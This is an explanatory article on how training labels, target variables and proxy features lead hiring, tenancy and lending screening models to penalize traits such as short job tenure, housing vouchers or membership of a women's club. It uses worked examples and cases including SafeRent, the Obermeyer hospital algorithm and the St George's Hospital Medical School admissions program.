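# How training data teaches hiring, tenancy and lending models which traits to penalize

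## How a screening model learns from past cases

A screening model is a formula that employers, landlords and lenders use to sort applicants, often before any person reads the application. It takes in information about an applicant and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to do the job, pay the rent or repay the loan. To build the formula, a company collects records of people whose outcomes it already knows, and a computer searches for the formula that best reproduces those outcomes. Computer scientists call the search training and the records training data.

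Learning from past cases predates screening software. In *How Risks Can Be Studied*, Durand (1941) asked American lenders for samples of their "good" and "bad" loans and compared the two sets of borrowers. In hiring, over 90% of US employers now use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

### From records to a recommendation

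Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from one hiring vendor, pymetrics, on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which the company designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. Software converts each person's play into a row of numbers. To build a model for a client, pymetrics uses the rows of at least 50 people who currently hold the job as positive examples and the rows of random people from its own database as negative ones. It then trains the model to distinguish the two groups.

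A new applicant plays the games, and the formula turns the resulting row of data into a score between 0 and 1. The system labels scores above 0.5 "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", though some clients prefer finer bands. On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5, and with about 2,400 applications per position, a recruiter is unlikely to look at those again.

The negative examples in this design are random strangers, some of whom might have done the job very well. The formula therefore measures resemblance to the current staff, and the employer shapes it mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples. Other vendors work differently. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors for *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. Eleven offered questionnaires, six analysed video interviews and six used games, with some overlap. Some trained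 on the client's own data, and some sold a ready-made model.

Lending models follow the same steps with different variables. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes one that its staff built to imitate industry practice. They took a national sample of credit records from June 2003 and looked at the same people again 18 months later. They labeled a person "bad" if any account had gone 90 days or more overdue or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a write-off, and "good" if nothing had gone wrong beyond, at most, a single delinquency of up to 30 days. They excluded everyone in between and trained the model on the remaining 200,437 people.

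The data included 312 facts from each person's credit file, such as the age of the oldest account. The computer split each fact into ranges, trying every possible split and keeping the one that best separated good borrowers from bad. "Oldest account three years old or less" might then become a yes-or-no column. A landlord's model can have the same structure, with a row for each past tenant and a label marking those who fell behind on the rent.

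### How a penalty arises

In the simplest models, which *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) calls scoring systems, the user multiplies each piece of information by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a fixed threshold. Many lending models also convert the total into a probability. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) uses X for all the information the lender enters about an applicant, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The score is s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), the probability of repayment given that information, and the lender accepts anyone whose score exceeds a cut-off τ.

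Durand's figures are small enough to train such a model by hand. One New England bank sent him 100 good loans and 100 bad ones, and for all but one of them it had noted how long the borrower had worked in the same occupation. Among the good loans, 22 borrowers had been there for less than three years. Among the bad loans, 30 had. Suppose a model receives only this one fact, as x = 1 for a short tenure and x = 0 otherwise, and starts with a weight of zero. It then scores everyone at 50%, which implies that 26 of the 52 short-tenure borrowers should have been good. Only 22 were. So training lowers the weight, compares predictions with records again, and carries on until the two agree. For logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, they agree at

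s = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.10 − 0.41x))

which gives 42% to a short-tenure borrower and 52% to anyone else. These are simply the shares in the records, 22 out of 52 and 77 out of 147. (They are so low because the bank sent equal numbers of good and bad loans. Durand shows the correction: if 2% of all the bank's loans went bad, the rate for short-tenure borrowers would be about 1.4 times that, or 2.8%.)

A model treats a trait as undesirable only in the sense that its formula gives the trait a negative number, here −0.41. The formula contains no concept of a job or of unreliability. If the column "less than three years in the occupation" were replaced with "uses a wheelchair" and the counts stayed the same, training would return the same −0.41. It would also return −0.41 if the bank's collectors had chased short-tenure borrowers sooner than others and so caused more of their loans to be marked bad,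 because the calculation doesn't include how the marks came about. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) states that the computer "takes its training examples as ground truth".

The penalty also applies to everyone who has the trait. With a cut-off of 50%, this model would reject every short-tenure applicant, although 22 of the 52 in the records had been good borrowers. Adding more information softens this, since a long record of punctual payments can outweigh a short tenure. Models with branching or curved formulas have no single weight for each trait, but they still penalize a trait whenever changing that one fact about an applicant lowers the score.

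### Terms for the parts

The target variable is the measurable outcome that developers train a model to predict. A label is the recorded value of that outcome for one past person. Both can differ from the true outcome, which is what the decision-maker wants to know. A feature, or variable, is any piece of information about a person that the model receives. A protected trait is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, and a proxy variable is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected trait.

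| Term | Hiring | Tenancy | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Still employed after one year | Any missed rent in the first year | Default within two years |
| Label | "Left" | "Missed rent" | "Defaulted" |
| True outcome | How well the person does the job | Whether the tenant pays and looks after the home | Whether the loan makes money |
| Feature | Years of experience | Monthly income | Number of late payments |
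| Protected trait | Sex | Race | Age |
| Proxy variable | Degree from a women's college | Previous postcode | Age of the oldest credit account |

Durand already saw that a loan's label can differ from its true outcome. In theory, he wrote, a good loan is one whose gross profit covers all its costs, including possible losses. But no lender could say exactly when a loan stopped being profitable, so lenders sorted their files by late payment, court action and write-offs, which they could see.

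Proxy variables matter because many models never receive a protected trait. The Federal Reserve notes that American credit records contain no personal demographic information except dates of birth. Yet when its staff matched the records to other government data, they found large differences between groups. Black people were less likely than others to have a mortgage or a revolving account such as a credit card, and much more likely to have a debt in collection. A model that rewards mortgages and penalizes debts in collection therefore uses features that carry some information about race.

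### Measures of accuracy and of unequal results

Two measures of accuracy are common in this field. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a model is calibrated, 8% of the borrowers it gives a risk score of 8% will default. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, the one-feature model above is perfectly calibrated on its own training data, but its AUC is only about 54%.

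Both measures compare scores with labels, so a model that reproduces a systematic error in the labels will look accurate. Barocas and Selbst argue that validity tests in general have this problem, because someone whose data are biased has no unbiased data to check the model against.

Analysts compare groups by dividing each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass the screen, by the highest rate of any group. In the pymetrics data, 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants earned a recommendation, a ratio of 0.90. This is above the 0.8 threshold below which US guidelines for employers see a warning sign, known as the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position, and counted only gaps too large to attribute to chance. They found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6%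 of the positions they could test, and those positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An average over many models can conceal this because the models that favour a group offset the ones that work against it.

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination that may be at issue in such cases. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Raghavan and colleagues explain that an employer accused of disparate impact can argue that the procedure is valid and that the business needs it.

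### Barocas and Selbst's account

The standard account of how discrimination enters a screening model is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), an essay published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) calls the essay seminal and counts six ways this can happen in it, five unintended and one deliberate. Each arises in an ordinary step of building the model, which is why Barocas and Selbst describe the discrimination as almost always unintentional and unusually hard to trace or to explain to a court.

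Bias can start with the choice of target variable, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Someone has to decide what counts as a "good employee", and reasonable people would choose different definitions. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition counts against them even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

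Training examples can introduce two further problems. First, past decisions may have been prejudiced, which makes the labels prejudiced too. If an employer always turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on its records can learn to do the same. Second, the sample may be lopsided. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm where a few older employees and many younger ones excel at a job, but the two groups have different credentials and backgrounds. Training will give most weight to the traits that distinguish the younger group, because most of the successes are in that group. In a footnote, they add that appraisals in a hostile workplace may be accurate but the hostility may have harmed the performance itself, a problem that better record-keeping would not catch.

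The choice of features also affects how accurately a model assesses different groups. A model that uses only the reputation of an applicant's university cannot distinguish between more and less capable applicants who attended less prestigious ones. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so the model assesses them less accurately. More detailed information about them often exists, but unlike the name of a university, it costs money to obtain.

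Proxies are hard to judge because a model that uses them may be predicting accurately. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It dropped the variable, knowing that distance can track race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious point at which a variable's correlation with a protected trait becomes worrying, or at which its usefulness excuses the correlation. They call such models "too good", in contrast to models that bad labels or thin samples have made "not good enough". The distinction is useful because better data would improve the models that are "not good enough" but might only make the "too good" ones more accurate.

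An employer could also use any of these steps to discriminate on purpose, by finding an innocent-looking variable that stands in for race and building the screen around it. The two authors call this masking, and they worry about it less than other writers do. They argue that discrimination is already so difficult to prove that a prejudiced employer has little need to go to the expense of hiding it this way.

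Even so, they did not advise employers against data-driven hiring. They told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that it has a real advantage over a manager's judgement, because a formal procedure leaves less room for one person's bias to affect one applicant's result. They also reported that some companies, by looking past credentials to other evidence of skill, had found capable people whom employers usually overlook and had made their clients' workforces more diverse. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, adds that writing a goal down formally can reveal the beliefs and values behind it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often cannot tell whether anyone discriminated, and that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect.

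These are good reasons, but they depend on somebody looking. Applying the same rules to everyone restrains a biased manager, but it also applies any mistake in the training data to every applicant. In the pymetrics data, 42 models screened people for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of those companies was also rejected by any other that used the same model. Barocas and Selbst therefore wanted employers to ask about disparate impact at the start, while they are still deciding how to define "good".

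## Choosing the outcome that marks a good employee, tenant or borrower

A company's records contain start dates, leaving dates, sales totals, payments and court cases, but no direct measure of who is "good". Before training can begin, somebody has to pick one of these to stand for what the company wants. This is easy for some tasks, such as spam filtering, because people roughly agree on which emails are spam, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out. They agree much less on whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late.

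After picking the column, the company must also decide how long to watch each person and where to draw the line between "good" and "bad". To use punctuality as a label, it needs a rule, such as counting more than five late arrivals in the first year as bad. It must also decide what to do with the people in between, whom the Federal Reserve's staff left out of training. Any of these decisions can move a person from one class to the other even though their behaviour is the same.

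### Two targets from one set of records

Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of lateness has no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose a firm employs 200 people, 100 of whom have an immigrant background. Because homes near the office are expensive, 60 of those 100 live far away, compared with 20 of the other 100. Traffic jams and cancelled trains make 30% of the distant employees late often enough to be labelled "bad", compared with 10% of those who live nearby. Employees with the same journey are equally punctual, whatever their background.

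The label still marks more immigrants than other employees as "bad". It marks 22 immigrants, of whom 18 are distant and 4 are nearby, and 14 other employees, of whom 6 are distant and 8 are nearby.

Now suppose the model sees a single fact about each applicant, whether they went to school abroad, and that this is true of all the immigrants and nobody else. The firm also knows who met the year's sales goal, which 55 of the immigrants and 50 of the others did. Logistic regression, the method applied earlier to Durand's loans, gives these weights:

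| Target variable | "Good" among 100 immigrants | "Good" among 100 others | Weight on "schooled abroad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely late | 78 | 86 | −0.55 |
| Met the sales goal | 55 | 50 | +0.20 |

The same fact about the same people is a penalty under one target and an advantage under the other. Nobody falsified anything, and every arrival time is correct. The trouble is that arrival times measure the journey as well as the employee. (Adding distance from work as an input would only shift the penalty onto distance, which affects three times as many immigrants as others.)

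### What employers use as the mark of a good employee

Five targets come up often in discussions of hiring, and each has a different blind spot.

| Target variable | What it measures | What it misses | Whom it may disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Whom recruiters chose | How anyone did in the job | Anyone recruiters tended to pass over |
| Manager ratings | A manager's opinion of the work | Work the manager doesn't see | Night and remote staff; anyone the manager is prejudiced against |
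| Sales | Revenue credited to one person | Help to colleagues; differences between territories | Part-time staff; people with poorer territories |
| Length of stay | Time until the person leaves | Quality of work; the reason for leaving | People with long journeys or caring duties |
| Punctuality | Arrival times | Everything after arrival | People who depend on public transport or take children to school |

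Past hiring decisions are probably the easiest target to obtain, since any firm that has kept its applications has them. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) describes a company that analyses a client's past hiring and then recommends only the applicants it expects the client to want. Such a model predicts recruiters' decisions, so if the recruiters judged talent poorly, even a perfectly accurate model will reproduce their mistakes. The pymetrics design has some of the same weakness, because its positive examples are people who got the job and still have it, not necessarily people who do it well.

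Manager ratings come from someone who has seen the person work, though a prejudiced manager will give prejudiced ratings. A salesperson with a wealthy district will usually outsell an equally able colleague with a poor one, and a full-time employee will outsell a part-time one, so sales figures are less objective than they look. The firm could divide sales by hours worked, or compare each person with the district average. Either change would alter how the staff rank, and therefore which traits the model penalizes.

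Employers like to use length of stay because replacing people is expensive and the leaving date is exact. But how long people stay depends partly on how the employer treats them. A woman who leaves because her colleagues harass her gets the same label as a man who leaves for better pay, and if many women leave because of harassment, the model will learn to predict that women don't stay. Evolv found that distance from work predicts who quits, and distance can correlate with race. Length of stay may therefore already differ by race, whatever variables the firm later removes.

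Researchers who build hiring models have not settled on a target either. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris and Dennis (2024) summarize a survey of the field that they wrote with five colleagues. Some models predict communication skills and others commitment. Experts assign the labels in some studies, and in others workers do so through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The material they label ranges from mock interviews to YouTube videos. Fabris and Dennis attribute some of this variety to the many stages of hiring, but they also take it as a sign that the field has no established best practice for choosing targets.

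Some of these targets are only distantly related to job performance. If a paid stranger watches a video and rates the speaker's communication skills, the label is the stranger's impression, and a model trained on such labels will predict how applicants strike people like that stranger. Fabris and Dennis want researchers to examine hiring models using validity theory, the branch of psychology that studies whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

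### What lenders count as a bad loan

Lenders vary less in the outcome they choose. Most credit-scoring models predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within the next two years, according to a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The *Amended Complaint* (2022) that two tenants and a charity filed against the screening company SafeRent Solutions, in a case described below, cites this report. The Federal Reserve's model used nearly the same definition, but over 18 months.

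Other targets are possible, and they can disagree completely. Suppose four people each borrow $10,000 and agree to repay it in 48 monthly instalments of $250. Each loan costs the lender $400 to set up and run. Ignoring late fees and the lender's own cost of borrowing, the results might be:

| Borrower | Any missed payment | 90 days behind within two years | Any write-off | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
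| Ana pays four instalments a month late | Bad | Good | Good | $1,600 |
| Ben repays everything after two months, with $150 interest | Good | Good | Good | −$250 |
| Carla pays for 30 months, then stops for good | Bad | Good | Bad | −$2,900 |
| Dev falls 90 days behind in the first year, then catches up | Bad | Bad | Good | $1,600 |

The usual target marks only Dev, who repaid in full, as bad. It marks Carla as good because she stopped paying only after the two years were over, even though she cost the lender $2,900. A model trained on many borrowers like these would penalize whatever people like Dev have in common, perhaps seasonal work or a household with one earner, and would not learn that people like Carla cause losses.

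Lenders have practical reasons for accepting this. The two-year label is available while the loan is still running, and it means the same thing at every bank. Counting any missed payment would produce a label even sooner, but it would put Ana, Carla and Dev in the same class and penalize people whose wages arrive irregularly. Write-offs reflect the lender's losses more closely, but they also depend on how hard its collectors tried.

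Profit is closest to Durand's idea of a good loan, but it penalizes Ben just for repaying early and favours people who carry expensive debt for a long time. It also depends on the interest rate the lender chose, so two equally reliable borrowers can get different labels because one pays a higher rate.

### What landlords count as a bad tenancy

For a landlord, the four obvious candidates are eviction filings, eviction judgments, unpaid rent and debts to former landlords.

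An eviction filing shows that a landlord started a court case. The tenant may have paid the next week or won the case. Some landlords file as soon as the rent is a few days late and others wait for months, so a model trained on filings would penalize tenants whose landlords file quickly. Judgments leave out the cases that landlords lost or abandoned, but they don't always concern money. Monica Douglas, one of the tenants suing SafeRent, had an eviction on her record. According to the *Amended Complaint*, her landlord had wanted the home for a relative and she could not move out fast enough. If a model were trained to predict evictions, she would get the same label in its training data as someone who had stopped paying rent.

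Unpaid rent is closer to what a landlord fears, but it doesn't show whether a tenant can't pay or is withholding rent until the heating works. Its main drawback is that the records are scattered across thousands of separate landlords' accounts. Debts to former landlords are easier to find once a landlord has passed them to a collection agency. They can include charges for damage and cleaning, so they can also indicate how the tenant treated the home. But they record what the landlord claims is owed, which the tenant may dispute.

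Credit records are much easier to buy than any of these, but a vendor that relies on them also adopts the outcome lenders chose to predict. A credit score estimates the chance of falling behind on a loan, and people do not treat all bills alike. The tenants suing SafeRent cite a 2019 Federal Reserve survey in which 7% of US consumers expected to fall short on a credit card bill and 4% on their rent or mortgage.

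### The SafeRent case

SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, sells landlords a score between 200 and 800 for each applicant. In its marketing, the company said it chose the score's inputs for their statistical power to predict "lease performance". It also said that high scorers "pay on time, treat the property with care, and stay for longer periods". A tenant can do well on one of these three outcomes and badly on another.

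In 2022, Mary Louis, Monica Douglas and the Community Action Agency of Somerville sued the company in Massachusetts. Louis and Douglas are Black women who pay part of their rent with housing vouchers, a federal subsidy that a local housing authority pays directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs alleged that the score relied heavily on eviction records and credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, and did not account for vouchers. They also cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. They argued that a score based on credit history would therefore exclude more Black and Hispanic applicants while doing little to predict whether the landlord would receive the rent.

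The argument about vouchers is about which outcome the model should be trained to predict. According to the plaintiffs, the average voucher holder in Massachusetts paid $423 a month towards rent and utilities in 2021, and the housing authority paid the landlord $1,159, or 73% of the total. If the whole $1,582 is treated as rent and two tenants, only one of whom has a voucher, each pay nothing for two months, the landlord loses $846 on the voucher holder and $3,164 on the other tenant. Both tenants get the same label if the target is "any missed payment", but very different ones if it is the share of the rent that reached the landlord. The plaintiffs added that the subsidy rises when a tenant's income falls, so the voucher holder is also less likely to miss a payment.

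SafeRent Solutions (2022) replied that the vouchers covered only part of the rent and that tenants owed the rest. It pointed out that the federal housing department's handbook allows owners to check subsidized applicants' credit and reject them if it is poor. It also argued that landlords make the decisions, because they set the minimum score. It noted that Douglas had got her apartment after an appeal.

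In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Kelley (2023) let the federal and state housing claims against SafeRent go ahead and dismissed the consumer-protection claims. At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they make a plausible case. Kelley thought they did, and wrote that the risk of a disparate impact is greater if a policy ignores how a voucher helps a tenant pay. The ruling left open whether credit history or some other factor caused any disparity, and no court decided who was right.

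That question never came to trial. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied any wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. It also agreed to change its practices for five years. Landlords who use its model for affordable housing will get a report with no SafeRent score and no recommendation to accept or decline the applicant. Landlords who use its other models can get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can introduce a revised score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization both sides accept, finds it valid for them. It may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company if it names the source.

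The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using the settlement against SafeRent as evidence that the allegations were true. The case therefore doesn't establish that the score was discriminatory or that it predicted badly. The most useful result may be the condition on future scores, which requires the company to show that a score works for voucher holders in particular, not just tenants in general.

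### What changing the target did in a hospital

The best measurements of how the choice of target affects a model's results come from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The model uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient's care will cost the following year. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra-care programme.

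The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. The model was a much worse guide to illness. At the score that triggered automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Likely causes include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. The mismatch between cost and illness is an example of label bias, a systematic error that makes labels differ from the true outcome, and it is why the model looked well calibrated.

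Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the target they predicted: total cost, costs from emergency visits and hospital stays that better care might have avoided, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three were reasonable choices. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying the patients with the highest spending. The top 3% of patients it chose accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

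The same paper's more famous result, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The simulation kept replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. That target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to HealthExec.

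These percentages don't apply to hiring, renting or lending, where the labels have other faults. An employer also can't measure past performance as precisely as a hospital can count chronic conditions. But any label can produce the same pattern if it reflects how an institution treated people as well as what they were like.

### How far business need settles the choice

Some writers conclude from cases like this that choosing a target is a value judgement. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a conference draft, Cofone (2025) argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome someone chose to predict. On this view, an employer who rejects a fairer model because it is "less accurate" has already decided whose definition of accuracy counts. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a similar argument about the hospital model. Cost would have passed a conventional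 validity test because it is well measured and reliable, but it was a poor stand-in for need among people with unequal access to care.

Businesses can't choose just any outcome to predict. A lender that ignored default would go bankrupt, and a bus company needs drivers who turn up on time. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target even for the hospital model, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry predicted cost too. There is also evidence that a better definition of the outcome won't remove some conflicts between accurate prediction and equal results across groups. Cofone quotes occupational psychologists who report that the selection tests that best predict performance also tend to produce the largest gaps between groups, though he disagrees with them.

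Business need rules out many targets. It is hard to see why a firm should judge programmers by their arrival times if nobody is waiting for them. But more than one target usually remains. At least three met the hospital's need, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled depending on which was chosen. A landlord needs rent whether the target is missed payments or rent received, but only the second gives any weight to a voucher. Choosing among targets that all meet the need means deciding whose mistakes and misfortunes will count, and business need isn't enough to make that decision.

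Requiring models to be "job related", as US employment law puts it, doesn't help much if that means only that their inputs correlate with something at work. Kim calls that reading tautological, because data mining selects variables for their correlations. She would ask what the correlation means, and in particular whether it is causal. The target needs similar scrutiny, because an employer can show that a model predicts lateness without showing that lateness matters in the job.

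Where several targets are defensible, the company can do as Obermeyer and colleagues did and train a model on each, then compare the models' accuracy and their results for each group before choosing one. This need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a follow-up study of the same health-care problem, presents a method for spotting the biased target. Its developers tried the method on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. The company does need to have recorded more than one outcome, so a firm that has kept only arrival times can't make the comparison.

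## When the labels record past prejudice

Past hiring decisions are convenient labels, but unlike the hospital's costs, which were at least recorded correctly, they can be wrong. A hiring decision is somebody's opinion of an applicant, and a prejudiced manager may have rejected someone who would have done the job well.

Deleting names and sex from the records doesn't solve this, because a model can still pass on the managers' prejudice through proxy variables.

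### How a women's club becomes a penalty

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of each are qualified. The managers hire 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else. Among both qualified and unqualified women, 40% list a women's club on their resumes, and no men do. The managers ignore the club, but they turn down more women than men.

The firm then trains a model on these decisions and gives it two facts about each applicant: whether the person is qualified and whether the resume mentions the club. Since the managers never hired anyone unqualified, the model learns to reject unqualified applicants, and mentioning the club affects its decisions only for qualified ones.

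| Qualified applicants | Number | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Women without the club | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Women with the club | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone without the club | 400 | 275 | 68.75% |

Without a column for sex, the model can't separate the first two rows. It can compare only the last two, and there the managers hired 50% of the people with the club and 68.75% of the people without it. To reproduce those shares, logistic regression has to give the club a weight of

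ln(50/50) − ln(275/125) = 0 − 0.79 = −0.79

The model penalizes the club even though women who listed it and women who didn't had the same 50% chance. The penalty arises because 250 of the 400 applicants who didn't list the club are men, whom the managers favoured. If the labels had recorded who was qualified, the club would have had a weight of zero, because half of the applicants are qualified both among those who listed it and among those who didn't.

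Measured by average score, the model is fairer than the managers. It gives qualified men 68.75% and qualified women 61.25%, a gap of 7.5 points, compared with the managers' 30. But screening applicants requires a cut-off. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 60%, all 250 qualified men pass, as do the 150 qualified women who are not in the club, while all 100 who are in the club fail. The selection rate for qualified women is then 60% of the men's, slightly worse than the managers' 62.5%. Every qualified applicant rejected is now a woman in the club, and the managers would have hired half of these women.

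(All this assumes that the label is the hiring decision. If the label is how well the people hired went on to perform, prejudice can push a model's scores the other way, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) explains.)

### How much of the prejudice a model inherits

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) derive a general formula for this effect. They base their definition of bias on correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in signs of sex or race, such as the name, and compare the responses. To test a model the same way, a researcher writes male-presenting and female-presenting versions of each application and has the model score both. The model's bias is the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female versions.

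Their Proposition 2 concerns a model that fits biased labels perfectly, given the inputs it receives:

bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(male version) − π(female version)]

E means an average. B is the label error, which is the recorded label minus the true one. The function π gives the probability that an application with given inputs came from a man.

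The bias with true labels is the gap that would remain if every label were correct. It isn't always zero, because signs of sex can stand in for relevant facts missing from the inputs. In the club example it is zero, because all the qualified applicants have the same true label.

The first bracketed expression is the gap in label error between the groups. If 1 means "hire" and 0 means "reject", each qualified person the managers rejected has an error of −1. The average error is −0.2 for qualified men and −0.5 for qualified women, so the gap is 0.3.

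The last factor measures how strongly the inputs reveal the group. A qualified applicant whose resume doesn't mention the club is a man with probability 250/400, or 0.625, and the probability is zero if the resume does mention it. Adding the club therefore changes π by 0.625, and 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.1875, which is the gap between 68.75% and 50%. If only 40% of the female versions mention the club, as in the real pool, the average change in π is 0.25 and the inherited bias is 0.075, which is the 7.5-point gap in average scores. If the inputs revealed sex completely, the last factor would be 1 and the model would reproduce all 30 points.

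The proof starts with a model that fits its labels perfectly, which predicts the expected true label plus the expected error. For any application, the expected error is an average of the men's error and the women's, weighted by π and 1 − π. This equals the women's average error plus the gap times π. Subtracting the female version's score from the male version's cancels the women's average error and leaves the gap times the change in π.

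The middle step assumes that label error depends only on the group, so that once we know an applicant's sex, nothing else in the application helps predict the error. This holds among the qualified applicants in the example but not in the full pool, because rejecting an unqualified woman is not an error.

Real prejudice probably often breaks this assumption. Suppose the managers dislike the club itself, and hire 35% of the qualified women who list it and 60% of those who don't. They still hire 50% of qualified women overall, so the formula still gives a bias of 18.75 points. But the hiring rate in the records is now 35% with the club and 72.5% without it, a gap of 37.5 points, which is twice the formula's figure. The formula is best used to explain the mechanism, and to estimate the size of the bias only where the prejudice is fairly uniform.

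It also describes a model with unlimited data. Isley and colleagues show that ridge regression, a common linear method, follows it almost exactly in smaller samples, and they confirmed this in an experiment using applications to a master's programme. Random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, can follow it less closely.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

An admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London had fields for both sex and race, so the selectors' prejudice could affect applicants' scores almost directly. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* traces the program to Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who began writing it in the 1970s. The school received about 2,500 applications a year, and its assessors rejected three quarters of them after reading only the form. Franglen, himself an assessor, studied how he and his colleagues made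 these choices and wrote rules to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently.

*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982, the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

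Franglen tuned his rules by hand to match the panel's gradings, which served as the labels. A modern vendor would let a computer search for the weights, but the logic is the same. According to IEEE Spectrum, the rules took 15 points off an applicant's score for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) that he was walking past an open office door in November 1986 when he noticed an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. He asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. He then asked Evans to mark the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the kind of change a correspondence experiment makes, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the applicant would get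 an interview with the first score but not with the second. The 18-point difference matches the penalties of 15 and three.

Others had already had the chance to stop the program. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. An internal review noticed that the program used names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference. When Franglen found Collier at the screen, he told him that it used to be worse.

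Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their race or sex. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), part of the official record of Parliament, the commission reported on 25 February 1988, and a minister confirmed four days later that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school had by then revised its procedures, and it offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

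The school had taken the program's agreement with its panel as proof that the program worked. That test could not have exposed the problem, because a version without the penalties would have matched the panel less often and so looked less accurate. Lowry and Macpherson emphasize that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. This is fair, but a program also removes the variation between assessors. An applicant with a foreign name might once have reached an assessor who didn't care about names, but after 1982 no such assessor was reading the forms.

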